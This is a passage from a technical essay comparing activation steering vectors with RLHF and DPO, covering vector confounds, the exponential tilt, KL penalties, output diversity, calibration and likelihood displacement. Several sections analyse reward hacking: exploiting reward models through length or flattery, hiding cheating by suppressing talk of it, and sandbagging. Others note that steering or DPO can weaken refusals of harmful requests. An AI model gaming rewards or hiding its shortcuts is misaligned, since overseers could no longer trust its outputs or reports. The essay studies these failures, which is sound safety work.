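A developer could compute a steering vector from examples of cheating and honest work without rewarding silence in this way. But if the reasoning in the cheating examples discussed the shortcut, and the honest examples had no shortcut to discuss, the vector would capture both cheating and talking about it. Subtracting the vector might mainly suppress the talk, which would leave the developer with the same problem as Google's penalty.

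### What else gets into a vector

A steering vector like this contains a confound, which is a difference between the two groups of examples that the developer did not intend. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) keeps every difference that survives averaging. Answer length is a confound that is easy to overlook. The original CAA avoided it by ending both prompts with a single letter, but length can still differ in methods that use whole answers.

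Take a toy model whose activations have two numbers. The first is 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a dishonest one, and the second is the answer's length divided by 50 tokens. A developer collects three pairs, in which the honest answers happen to be longer because they include explanations:

| Pair | Honest answer | Dishonest answer | Difference in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 tokens | 40 tokens | (1, 2.0) |
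| 2 | 110 tokens | 35 tokens | (1, 1.5) |
| 3 | 90 tokens | 40 tokens | (1, 1.0) |
| Average | 113 tokens | 38 tokens | (1, 1.5) |

The steering vector is (1, 1.5), where the first coordinate measures honesty and the second measures answer length. Adding it at strength 1 moves the activation one unit towards honesty, but also shifts it along the length direction as much as 75 extra tokens would. Answer length accounts for about 69% of the vector's squared norm. More pairs of the same kind would not remove this confound, because every pair contains it.

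A reward model trained on these pairs could learn the same mistake, and reinforcement learning would then keep making answers longer as long as the gain in score exceeded the added KL penalty. The vector instead adds a fixed push of 1.5 units, scaled by a multiplier the developer chooses. A confound in a vector is therefore easier to contain than one in a reward, provided the developer notices it.

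The fix is to add pairs in which the honest answer is shorter, so that the length differences cancel out. Panickssery and colleagues balanced the letters A and B for the same reason. Balancing works only for confounds that somebody has thought of, and some are much harder to spot than length.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) discusses vectors that contrast a model's successes with its failures on a task where the answer is "entailment" or "contradiction". If most of the failures have the same label, the vector captures the difference between the labels. It can then act as a "superficial label override", pushing the model towards one answer without improving its reasoning. Using principal component analysis instead of averaging did not solve the problem. Possible remedies include balancing the labels and removing the part of the vector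 that directly favours certain output tokens.

Another confound affects vectors for abstract values. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) compares a vector for Kant's ethics with one for a rival framework. A test that used only the Kantian vector might show a shift towards Kantian answers and count it as a success. If the rival vector produces the same shift, the effect probably comes from something the two share, such as a general push towards moral language. One can split two vectors of length 1 into a shared part s, which is their average, and a specific part d:

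$$v_K = s + d,\quad v_U = s - d,\qquad \lVert s\rVert^2 = \frac{1+c}{2},\quad \lVert d\rVert^2 = \frac{1-c}{2}$$

where c is the cosine similarity between them. At c = 0.9, the shared part makes up 95% of each vector's squared length, and only 5% distinguishes one ethical theory from the other. Testing a rival's vector is a cheap check, and it would be useful for many of the behaviours that researchers say they have steered.

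Perfectly balanced examples can still give a vector with unwanted effects, because the model may store two features in overlapping directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of steering towards positive sentiment, which also makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) proposes separating such mixtures by computing many difference vectors from individual tokens, training a sparse autoencoder on them, and steering with each resulting component to find out what it does. This makes the vector easier to understand, but someone still has to judge which components to keep.

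Averaging examples into a steering vector also doesn't measure whether the steered model's answers are useful or even coherent. CAA's formula uses only activations on the examples, so it would produce the same vector even if the steered model wrote nonsense. A reward model tends to give nonsense a low score because labellers reject it, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to ordinary text. With steering, the only protection is for a person to check the answers and reduce the steering strength.

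It is hard to tell from a steering vector alone how well it will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested whether a larger gap between the activations on positive and negative examples leads to better steering, and found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviours. To know whether a vector works, a developer has to run the model with it and score the output, so steering still needs an evaluator.

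### Whether steering escapes the evaluator

Whether steering avoids reward hacking depends on how the developer finds and chooses the vector. Cao and colleagues train steering vectors to minimise a version of the DPO loss, and Sinii and colleagues train theirs to maximise a reward. Mistakes in the labels or the reward can therefore affect these vectors, as they would if the developer trained the model's weights instead.

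Using so few parameters may give some protection, because a constant vector has trouble expressing an exploit that depends on details of the task, such as writing code that works only for the inputs its tests check. But a single direction can plausibly make answers longer, more confident and more flattering, which are among the most common ways to fool a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, relied more on simple features such as length. If the same holds when training changes only a few parameters, preference-trained vectors could rely on such features especially heavily. This is a guess, because the study did not vary the number of trained parameters.

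CAA seems less vulnerable to flawed human labels than some supporters of steering argue. They say that once people mark certain outputs as better, a model may learn what people rate highly instead of what is honest, and they include CAA in this criticism because it needs labelled examples. But a wrong label in CAA distorts the average by a fixed amount, and the method doesn't then search for more outputs that exploit the error.

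Optimising hard against any imperfect measure is dangerous, even if the measure uses no human labels. One label-free method trains its intervention on the differences between a model's activations after "You are honest" and after "You are dishonest". The aim was to make steering in opposite directions move the activations in opposite directions. Instead, training drove the activations far apart along dimensions the model was not using, which gave an excellent training score but did nothing useful. A penalty on KL divergence was not enough to prevent this.

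Even when a vector comes from plain averaging, developers usually try several layers and strengths and keep the setting that scores best. Suppose 14 settings are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two points. The setting with the highest score will, on average, appear about 3.4 points better than it is. AxBench guarded against this by choosing the strength on one set of instructions and reporting the score on another, but the same language model judged both. If that model overrates a certain style, the search will favour strengths that produce that style, and testing on new instructions won't reveal the mistake.

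Choosing a steering setting by its score puts far less pressure on the evaluator than reinforcement learning does. A choice among 14 settings can carry at most 3.8 bits of information from the judge to the model, whereas a reinforcement learning run can use thousands of scored answers in every step. The pressure is very low when a developer computes a vector once, picks a strength from a short list and reads the answers. It rises if the developer also keeps rewriting the contrasting examples until the score goes up, and a large automated search over vectors could make it very high.

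### What each method can reach

Reinforcement learning also cannot reinforce a good answer that the model never writes, which is the exploration problem Greenblatt described. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average and writes 16 solutions, the chance that at least one is right is about 1.6%. In a batch of 128 problems this hard, about two would have a correct solution to reinforce.

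The KL penalty also limits how much training can raise the probability of a rare answer. With β = 0.1, an answer that scores one point above the rest becomes about 22,000 times as likely at the optimum. This makes a one-in-1,000 answer dominant but raises a one-in-a-billion answer only to about one in 45,000. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, an answer that starts with zero probability must stay at zero, because any other value would make the KL divergence infinite.

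These limits are less strict in practice. Training can reward partial successes, which makes better answers more likely in later rounds. The KL limit disappears when developers drop the penalty. The need to sample a behaviour first can also help developers, because training cannot reinforce a reward hack that the model never tries.

Developers can make a steering vector for a behaviour that the model almost never produces, because CAA uses the model's activations on an answer that they supply. This could help with Greenblatt's concern about sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability.

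Steering with a vector built from contrasting examples requires the model to already represent the difference between them. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tests this with labelled answers to questions. The researchers built one vector from 80 pairs in which the model favoured the correct answer and another from 80 in which it favoured the wrong one. For both, they subtracted the activations for wrong answers from those for correct ones. If the vectors captured correctness, they should have pointed the same way, but they pointed in opposing directions once projected into the space the researchers were studying. The vectors seem to have reflected which answers the model favoured rather than which were labelled correct.

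Steering towards truth is seriously limited by what the model already knows. If the model holds a misconception, labelling the right answer does not add the missing knowledge to the vector, and applying the vector may push the model towards the answer it was already likely to give. Reinforcement learning with a reliable checker can do better, provided the model sometimes produces the right answer by chance. Neither method is well suited to teaching a fact the model has never encountered. Supervised training on the fact is the more natural choice.

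### An experiment to separate the explanations

If steered models turn out to be less prone to reward hacking than models trained with RLHF, there are two plausible explanations. Averaging examples may be safer because it does not select answers by their score. Or any vector may be safer, even one trained on a reward, because a vector can express fewer exploits. The design of Gao and colleagues could tell these apart. A gold reward model would label one set of answer pairs, and a proxy would learn from them. Researchers would then compare four ways of changing the same model:

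| Method | Source of the change | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| CAA at increasing strengths | The labelled pairs | A vector without selection by score |
| CAA with layer and strength chosen by the proxy | The pairs and a small search | Weak selection |
| One vector per layer, trained on the proxy | Reinforcement learning | Strong selection with few parameters |
| All weights, trained on the proxy | Reinforcement learning | Strong selection with many parameters |

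The researchers would plot the gold score against the proxy score for each method. KL divergence would be a poor basis for comparison, because Gao and colleagues found that different methods use very different amounts of it for the same gain. If selection by score causes the damage, the gap between proxy and gold scores should be nearly as large for the reward-trained vectors as for full training, and small for plain CAA. If having few parameters protects a model, the gap for the reward-trained vectors should be close to that for plain CAA.

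Answer length could confound this comparison. If the preferred answers in the pairs are longer, both the proxy and the CAA vector will reflect length, and the proxy score will rise faster than the gold score even without any selection. The researchers would need a second set of pairs with balanced lengths. They would also have to vary the number of pairs, since the proxies in the original study were almost useless below about 2,000 comparisons, while La Cava and Tagarelli computed their vectors from 100.

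A gold reward model also misses some hacks, so it would help to count some directly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) provides coding and command-line tasks with planted exploits that a program can detect. Researchers could steer one copy of a model with a vector computed from examples that contain no planted exploit, train another copy with a reward that the exploit satisfies, and count how often each uses the exploit. A third copy, steered with a vector trained on the same reward, would show whether a few thousand numbers per layer are enough to learn the exploit.

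## What each method does to output probabilities

For RLHF with a KL penalty, an exact formula describes the optimal change, which multiplies the probability of each complete answer by a factor that depends on the answer's reward. A steering vector added just before the output layer also multiplies probabilities, but one token at a time, by factors that depend on how the model represents each token.

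### The exponential tilt

Take a single prompt with a finite list of possible answers, and leave the prompt out of the notation. RLHF looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) handles this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier μ, a constant that charges for any departure from a total of 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

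$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \beta - \mu = 0$$

Only the first two terms depend on the answer. Solving for π(y) and choosing μ to make the total 1 gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,\exp(r(y')/\beta)$$

This is the exponential tilt of the reference model. Two answers with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model. If one answer scores a point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and 7.4 when β is 0.5. The formula describes the ideal result, and an actual training run may stop well short of it because it has a limited number of samples.

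A model produces tokens, however, and the reward arrives only when the answer is complete. To apply the tilt one token at a time, the model would need to know how well each possible beginning tends to turn out. Let s be the text so far, and define its value as

$$V(s) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\left[\exp(r(y)/\beta)\right]$$

The average covers every way in which the reference model might finish the answer. The best probability for the next token a is then

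$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V(sa)-V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

where sa is the text with a added to the end. Suppose that β is 0.5 and a correct answer earns 1. If the model starts with "First", it goes on to get the answer right half the time, and if it starts with "Obviously", it does so a tenth of the time. The averages of exp(r/β) are 4.2 and 1.6, so the tilt makes "First" 2.6 times as likely relative to "Obviously" as it was before. Neither word earns anything by itself. Nobody can compute these averages exactly for a real model, because the number of possible continuations is astronomical, so training has to estimate them from samples. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) uses the model's own logits to represent such values.

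### A vector just before the output layer

With W for the unembedding matrix, adding a vector u to the final activation h gives the logits

$$W(h+u) = Wh + Wu$$

The logit of token i therefore changes by e_i · u, where e_i is its output embedding, a row of W. After the softmax, its probability is

$$p_u(i\mid s) = \frac{p(i\mid s)\,\exp(e_i\cdot u)}{\sum_j p(j\mid s)\,\exp(e_j\cdot u)}$$

This has the same form as the exponential tilt, with e_i · u in place of the reward divided by β. But a reward can give any score to any answer, whereas here each token's score must be the dot product of its embedding with the same vector u. Tokens with similar embeddings therefore get similar scores, so a vector that raises the score of "wedding" tends to raise that of "bride" too. In GPT-2-XL, u has 1,600 numbers and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the tokens' scores can't all be set independently.

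Training the weights does not remove this limit. A trained model also computes its output probabilities from a final activation and an unembedding matrix, so at any one point in a text, a well-chosen u could do almost everything that training could. But training can move h differently at every point, whereas a fixed u can only raise the odds of "First" over "Obviously" by the same factor on every prompt, including prompts where "Obviously" leads to better answers.

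A developer can still account for later tokens by training u on a reward, as Sinii and colleagues did with the last-layer vector that favoured the opening word "To".

### A worked example

Suppose a model has three possible answers, each one token long, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The third has a reward of 1, the other two have a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. The tilt multiplies the third answer's weight by e², or 7.39, and leaves the other two unchanged. Dividing by the new total, 1.639, raises the third answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.451.

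Now suppose a developer tries to reach the same probability with a vector u whose dot product with the second answer's embedding is half of its dot product with the third's. The dot product with the first answer's embedding is zero. To bring the third answer to 0.451, the vector has to raise its logit by 2.65, which also raises the second answer's logit by 1.33:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | KL from reference (nats) |
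|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Exponential tilt | 0.366 | 0.183 | 0.451 | 0.408 |
| Steering vector | 0.190 | 0.359 | 0.451 | 0.525 |

The first two answers have equally low rewards. The tilt keeps them in their original ratio of 2 to 1, but the vector makes the second more likely than the first. Both methods give an expected reward of 0.451, but the vector moves the distribution further from the original because it also shifts probability onto the second answer. No distribution with that expected reward has a smaller KL divergence from the original than the tilt.

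The RLHF objective, reward minus β times the KL divergence, is 0.247 for the tilt and 0.189 for the vector. Reducing the vector's strength raises the objective to at most 0.195, when the third answer has a probability of 0.36.

With only three answers and thousands of dimensions, a different vector u could probably raise the third logit without changing the other two. But it would also change the logits of the thousands of other tokens in a real vocabulary.

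### Minimally Invasive Steering

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, take the exponential tilt as their ideal and look for the steered distribution closest to it. Their method, MISVO, adds a separate vector u_t just before the output layer at each position t of the response, and searches for new vectors for every prompt. This is much more flexible than using one fixed vector, but the steered model usually still cannot match the tilt exactly, because u_t is the same whichever words the model has written before position t. Among the distributions MISVO can produce, maximising the RLHF objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the steered distribution to the tilt.

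The difficulty is computing the KL penalty for whole responses. A vector at an early position changes the text that all later tokens follow, so estimates from samples are noisy. Entesari and colleagues replace the penalty at each position with a quadratic approximation based on Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a distribution is to a small change:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_u\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{i\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(Wu)_i\big]$$

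The right-hand side is half the variance of the logit shifts, with each token weighted by its reference probability. It is zero when every logit rises by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two vectors of equal length can give very different values, because one may move the logits of likely tokens apart while the other mainly affects tokens the model would almost never choose.

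In the worked example, the tilt's shifts are 0, 0 and 2. Half their variance is 0.18 nats, less than half of the true value, 0.408. For the steering vector, the approximation gives 0.396 nats instead of 0.525. If the tilt's shifts were a tenth as large, the approximation would give 0.0018 nats instead of 0.0020. So the penalty is accurate for weak steering but can be far off for strong steering.

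At each step, MISVO writes 16 or 32 responses and scores them. It then updates the vectors by policy gradient, while the penalty pulls them back towards zero. After 16 or 32 steps, it returns the highest-scoring response it has found. The researchers compared it with AISP, an earlier method that also searches over vectors before the output layer, and with best-of-N, which writes the same total number of responses without steering and keeps the best. One task used a preference reward model on questions from Reddit-style discussions, and the other used the percentage of tests that a program passed:

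| Model | Preference reward: best-of-N | AISP | MISVO | Tests passed: best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 | not run | not run | not run |

The AISP figures for code come from the better of two settings. MISVO had the highest score in five of the seven comparisons and tied with best-of-N in another.

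MISVO's penalty reduced how much the vectors changed the model's probabilities. Over 100 prompts with the smallest model, MISVO's final vectors had a KL divergence of 47.5 nats, compared with 162.2 for the same search without a penalty and 303.9 for AISP. MISVO also had the highest reward of the three, though only by about 0.3. A plain penalty on the length of the vectors kept the divergence to 0.92 nats, but the reward was lower than with best-of-N. A different penalty weight might have changed that result.

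Steering still produced a large KL divergence for the reward it gained. Choosing the best of 256 responses cannot make any response more than 256 times as likely, so its divergence is at most log 256, or 5.5 nats. This method reached a reward of 8.89, while MISVO reached 9.60 with several times the divergence. The comparison is rough because the researchers measured MISVO's divergence on text written by the unsteered model. The preference results are also less reliable because the same reward model guided the search and judged the result. They describe the best response found during the search, which may be much better than a typical response from the final steered model.

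### Steering at an earlier layer

Most steering experiments add the vector around the middle of the model, where its effect on the logits is harder to predict. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the steered logits as

$$\mathrm{LN}\big(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big)\,W^\top$$

where LN is the final normalisation and h here stands for the activation at the layer where steering takes place. The term αv is the part of the vector that the residual stream carries straight to the output. R(α) contains everything else, including what the later layers compute in response to the vector. Because R(α) depends on the text, earlier-layer steering can draw on whatever the model has already worked out about the prompt, perhaps including where its answer is heading. But the operation does not estimate how much reward each continuation would earn, as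 the tilt requires.

Turner and colleagues measured how their wedding vector, added at layer 16 of GPT-2-XL, changed the probabilities of individual tokens. They ran the model with and without the vector on 500 documents, about 500,000 tokens, and averaged the change in log-probability for each token that appeared more than 20 times. The log-probability of "bride" rose by 1.62, which makes it about five times as likely, and that of "wedding" rose by 1.03. "Married", "dress" and "dating" also rose. Most other tokens changed little. "Image" fell the most, becoming about 30% less likely, and the tokens that fell had no obvious theme.

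The probabilities of "OG" and "08" rose more than that of "dress", although neither has an obvious connection to weddings. The researchers suspect that the model stores them in directions that overlap with the one for weddings. Both are rare in this text, so doubling their probabilities does little harm. A vector for honesty that happened to favour a common word would be a bigger problem.

They also compared the vector with putting the word "weddings" before each sentence. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The vector multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on sentences about weddings and by 0.994 on others. The prompt multiplied it by 0.890 on wedding sentences but by 1.132 on the others, making predictions worse. At this strength, the vector changed the probabilities for wedding text and had little effect on other text.

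This result seems to conflict with a theorem from Taimeskhanov and colleagues that any small amount of steering makes a model worse at predicting text. For small α, they estimate the damage as α² times half the average variance of the logit shifts at α = 1, the same quantity as in the Fisher penalty. They observed the predicted U-shaped curve when they steered real models on a million tokens of web text. However, the theorem assumes that the model has learned its data perfectly, so any change makes its predictions worse. GPT-2-XL's predictions are far from perfect, and a small amount of steering can improve them slightly. RLHF would also count as damage by the theorem's reasoning, because it moves a model away from predicting ordinary text.

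As α grows, αv dominates the sum inside the normalisation, and the output approaches a distribution that depends only on the vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used this to see which tokens each vector promotes. A strong vector for joy made "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the most likely next tokens. A strong vector for lying promoted "absurd" and "thieves", but also "truth", so a vector can promote a topic along with the behaviour a developer wanted.

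An activation's individual dimensions can also favour different tokens. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) steered one attention head in Llama-2-7B-Chat while the model answered yes-or-no questions. An attention head is one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. Without steering, the model answered 70.5% correctly. Steering the whole head with an existing method raised this to 73.7%, while steering one of its 128 dimensions raised it to 74.5%. Steering some of the other dimensions lowered accuracy.

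In the example examined, the best dimension raised the probability of "yes" and lowered that of "no" on a question whose answer was yes. The example doesn't show how much of the gain came from better answers and how much from a general shift towards "yes", which would also raise accuracy on a test where "yes" is the more common answer.

### From steering strength to behaviour

People who use steering mostly want to know how often a behaviour will appear at a given strength. When there are only two possible answers, the logit formula predicts that the log-odds of an answer, log(p/(1 − p)), will change in proportion to the strength, so the probability will follow an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. If an answer starts at log-odds of −4, the model gives it 1.8% of the time. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises this to 12%, a second increase of 2 raises it to 50%, and a third to 88%.

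Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found this pattern with vectors added well before the output layer. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say certain things, such as that it would do whatever it takes to get what it wants. Each of five sets had 1,000 questions and represented a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The researchers made a CAA vector for each persona, varied its strength m, and placed up to 128 example answers in the prompt. Their model of the result is

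$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here p is the probability that the model answers as the persona would, N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. This α is not the steering strength. The constant b reflects the model's initial tendency to answer as the persona would. The effects of steering and examples add together, so each can substitute for the other.

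The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with measurements at steering strengths that the researchers had left out of the fit. It also predicted how many examples it would take for the persona to become dominant at each strength, with a correlation of 0.97. Because the sigmoid is steep in the middle, a model that shows the behaviour 2% of the time may look safe, yet a few more examples in the prompt or a little more steering could make the behaviour common.

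The straight line holds only over a limited range of steering strengths, from −3 to 3 for the three dark personality traits and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilist personas. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and in some models, including Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues report that their formula fits averages over many questions better than individual ones. Their result does not show that a vector has the same effect on every question, and a developer who has to prevent every failure cannot rely on the average effect.

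For a choice between two answers, the exponential tilt also adds the difference in their rewards, divided by β, to the log-odds. Lowering β in RLHF can therefore affect output probabilities in much the same way as raising the strength of a steering vector. The methods differ in that a reward can favour "yes" on one question and "no" on the next.

With more than two possible answers, strengthening the vector can make a favoured token less likely. In the worked example, the second answer's probability rises from 0.30 to a peak of 0.38, when its logit has risen by 0.9, and then falls as the third answer overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall in this way in a simplified model, and they saw the same pattern in real models. The peak comes at different strengths on different prompts, which is one reason a single strength rarely suits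 all of them.

### How feedback training narrows the distribution

The tilt can make a model's answers more or less varied. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. In the worked example, it rises from 0.90 to 1.04 nats because the tilt makes an unlikely answer more common. With β at 0.1 instead of 0.5, however, the third answer would have a probability of 99.96%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of β in RLHF and DPO.

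At those values, a small difference in people's preferences becomes a large difference in the model's behaviour. Suppose that 55% of people prefer answer A to answer B and the reference model gives each half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With β at 0.1, the tilted model gives A 88% of the time. With β at 0.01, it gives B about once in 500 million times, although 45% of people prefer B.

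*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this pressure to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only restrains. If nothing opposes it, any answer with less than the top reward ends up with zero probability.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether such training affects only a model's default answers or also its ability to give others on request. They used questions about everyday decisions in which two cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, lead to different but reasonable choices. They trained models towards one of the two values with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or a simplified version of RLHF, which computed the expected reward and the KL penalty exactly over the listed answers instead of sampling responses.

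The trained side soon became the default, even on topics left out of training. The models then got worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the opposite side, and a weaker KL penalty worsened this decline under both DPO and RLHF. In most of these failures, the model could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. Much less often, it recognised the answer but did not choose it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the new default.

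Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained their models on a one-sided signal, whereas developers normally train for many goals at once. They steered the models with prompts, so it is unknown whether a steering vector could still have brought out the missing view. Pushing a model towards one side with a vector instead of training would be easier to undo, because removing the vector restores the original model.

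Work from 2023 by Kirk and colleagues had already found that RLHF made a model's answers less diverse, but newer measurements put much of the loss at a different stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version learns to reason at length before answering, and the Instruct version answers directly. RL-Zero skips supervised fine-tuning and DPO and goes straight to reinforcement learning. These are the changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

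| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss in both full pipelines. Think learned from the written reasoning of only two other models, while Instruct had more varied examples, which Karouzos and colleagues consider the likely reason for the difference between them. DPO caused a larger loss where more remained after fine-tuning. The last stage used verifiable rewards, and Think's developers had switched off the KL penalty, so the table does not show what RLHF with a learned reward model would do.

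Some loss of diversity is welcome because it comes from removing wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, just 38% of the decline remained on a set of short programming tasks, compared with 83% on a test of following precise instructions. In creative writing, an automatic judge preferred Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the stories had become much more alike. RL-Zero, which had not been rewarded for writing stories, kept its variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time.

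Measurements of individual tokens give somewhat different results. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), Mistral-7B's average next-token entropy over 200 questions was 1.175 in the base model, 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.776 after DPO, so DPO accounted for most of the decline. Token entropy and variety of answers need not change together, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. The paper cites a finding that training with verifiable rewards can raise token entropy while final answers become less varied.

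Measured diversity also depends on which differences count. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counts answers as different only if they differ in a way that matters for the task. By this measure, neither DPO nor GRPO (a common reinforcement learning algorithm) made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers less diverse, and sometimes the answers became more diverse. However, the starting model had already been trained on feedback, so it may have had little diversity left to lose.

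Feedback training can also affect calibration. A model is well calibrated if answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. The tilt does not preserve calibration. If a calibrated model is 70% sure of an answer and the reward model scores that answer one point higher than the alternative, training with β at 0.1 would raise its confidence to 99.998% without any new evidence. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* says that models trained with RLHF or DPO tend to be highly confident whether or not they are right, but the evidence it cites dates from 2023. *The Alignment Tax* found that token entropy still carried some information after DPO. On questions where the sampled answers all agreed, it scored 0.603 as a signal of uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance.

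A steering vector can also disturb calibration. Adding 2 to the log-odds of an answer would raise a well-calibrated probability of 70% to about 95%, whatever concept the vector represents. Developers who rely on a model's probabilities would have to check them after either steering or reinforcement learning.

### When DPO lowers the preferred answer

DPO aims to shift output probabilities in the same way as RLHF, but its loss depends only on how the probability of the preferred answer changes relative to that of the rejected one. Suppose the preferred answer falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the rejected one from 0.3 to 0.03. The loss falls because the ratio between them has risen from 1.7 to 8.3. The total probability of all other answers has also grown from 20% to 72%, and the loss doesn't depend on what those answers are.

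Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and show that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. They used DPO to train small models on statements to agree or disagree with, and report the largest fall in the preferred word's probability, averaged over ten prompts. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised the probability of other words, including "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised those of "No" and "Never".

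The logit-gap identity helps to explain this. On a single pair of words, DPO pushes the final activation along the difference between their output embeddings, as a steering vector would. Imagine embeddings with only one number, a scale of agreement on which "Yes" is 1, "No" is −1 and "Never" is −2. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, which simply means more agreement, and the word that gains most from it is "Yes":

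| Shift along the difference | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.76 |

Training makes "No" more likely relative to "Never" at every step, as intended, but the model ends up giving the opposite answer. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, the effect depends on how much of the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" points towards unrelated or opposite words.

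The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drop came mainly from pairs in which the model represented the two responses similarly. Removing those pairs prevented the drop and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the penalty for moving away from the reference model in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, one that penalises changes only to the probabilities of answers in the training data. If some answer outside the data has a higher reward, every optimal solution to that objective cuts the probabilities of the answers in the data, including the preferred ones,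 to at most 37% of their reference level. The DPO loss therefore does not distinguish the intended solution from this one. They propose a modified loss whose penalty grows as an answer's probability falls, and report that it reduced displacement while performing about as well as DPO.

Many developers instead add a term that rewards the model for keeping preferred answers likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term and found only a small, temporary dip in the probability of preferred answers. The experiment had no run without the term, so it does not show how far the probability would otherwise have fallen.

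These experiments tested DPO, and the problem should be less severe in full RLHF. If the probability of "Yes" starts to rise there, the model will produce it during training, and the next update will lower its probability again, provided the reward model gives that answer a low score.

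## Control of behaviour when both methods get the same data

DPO can fail to teach the behaviour it is meant to teach, as Razin and colleagues found with refusals, but it can work very well when the preference pairs contrast more clearly. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, gave DPO and three steering methods the same safety data, and DPO prevented far more harmful answers than any of the three. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether steering can replace preference training, although it did not include online reinforcement learning.

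### DPO and three steering methods on the same pairs

Guan and colleagues used 5,406 examples from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one safe and one unsafe response. They tested three instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. DPO trained a rank-16 LoRA to prefer the safe responses. The steering methods contrasted the models' activations on the same safe and unsafe responses.

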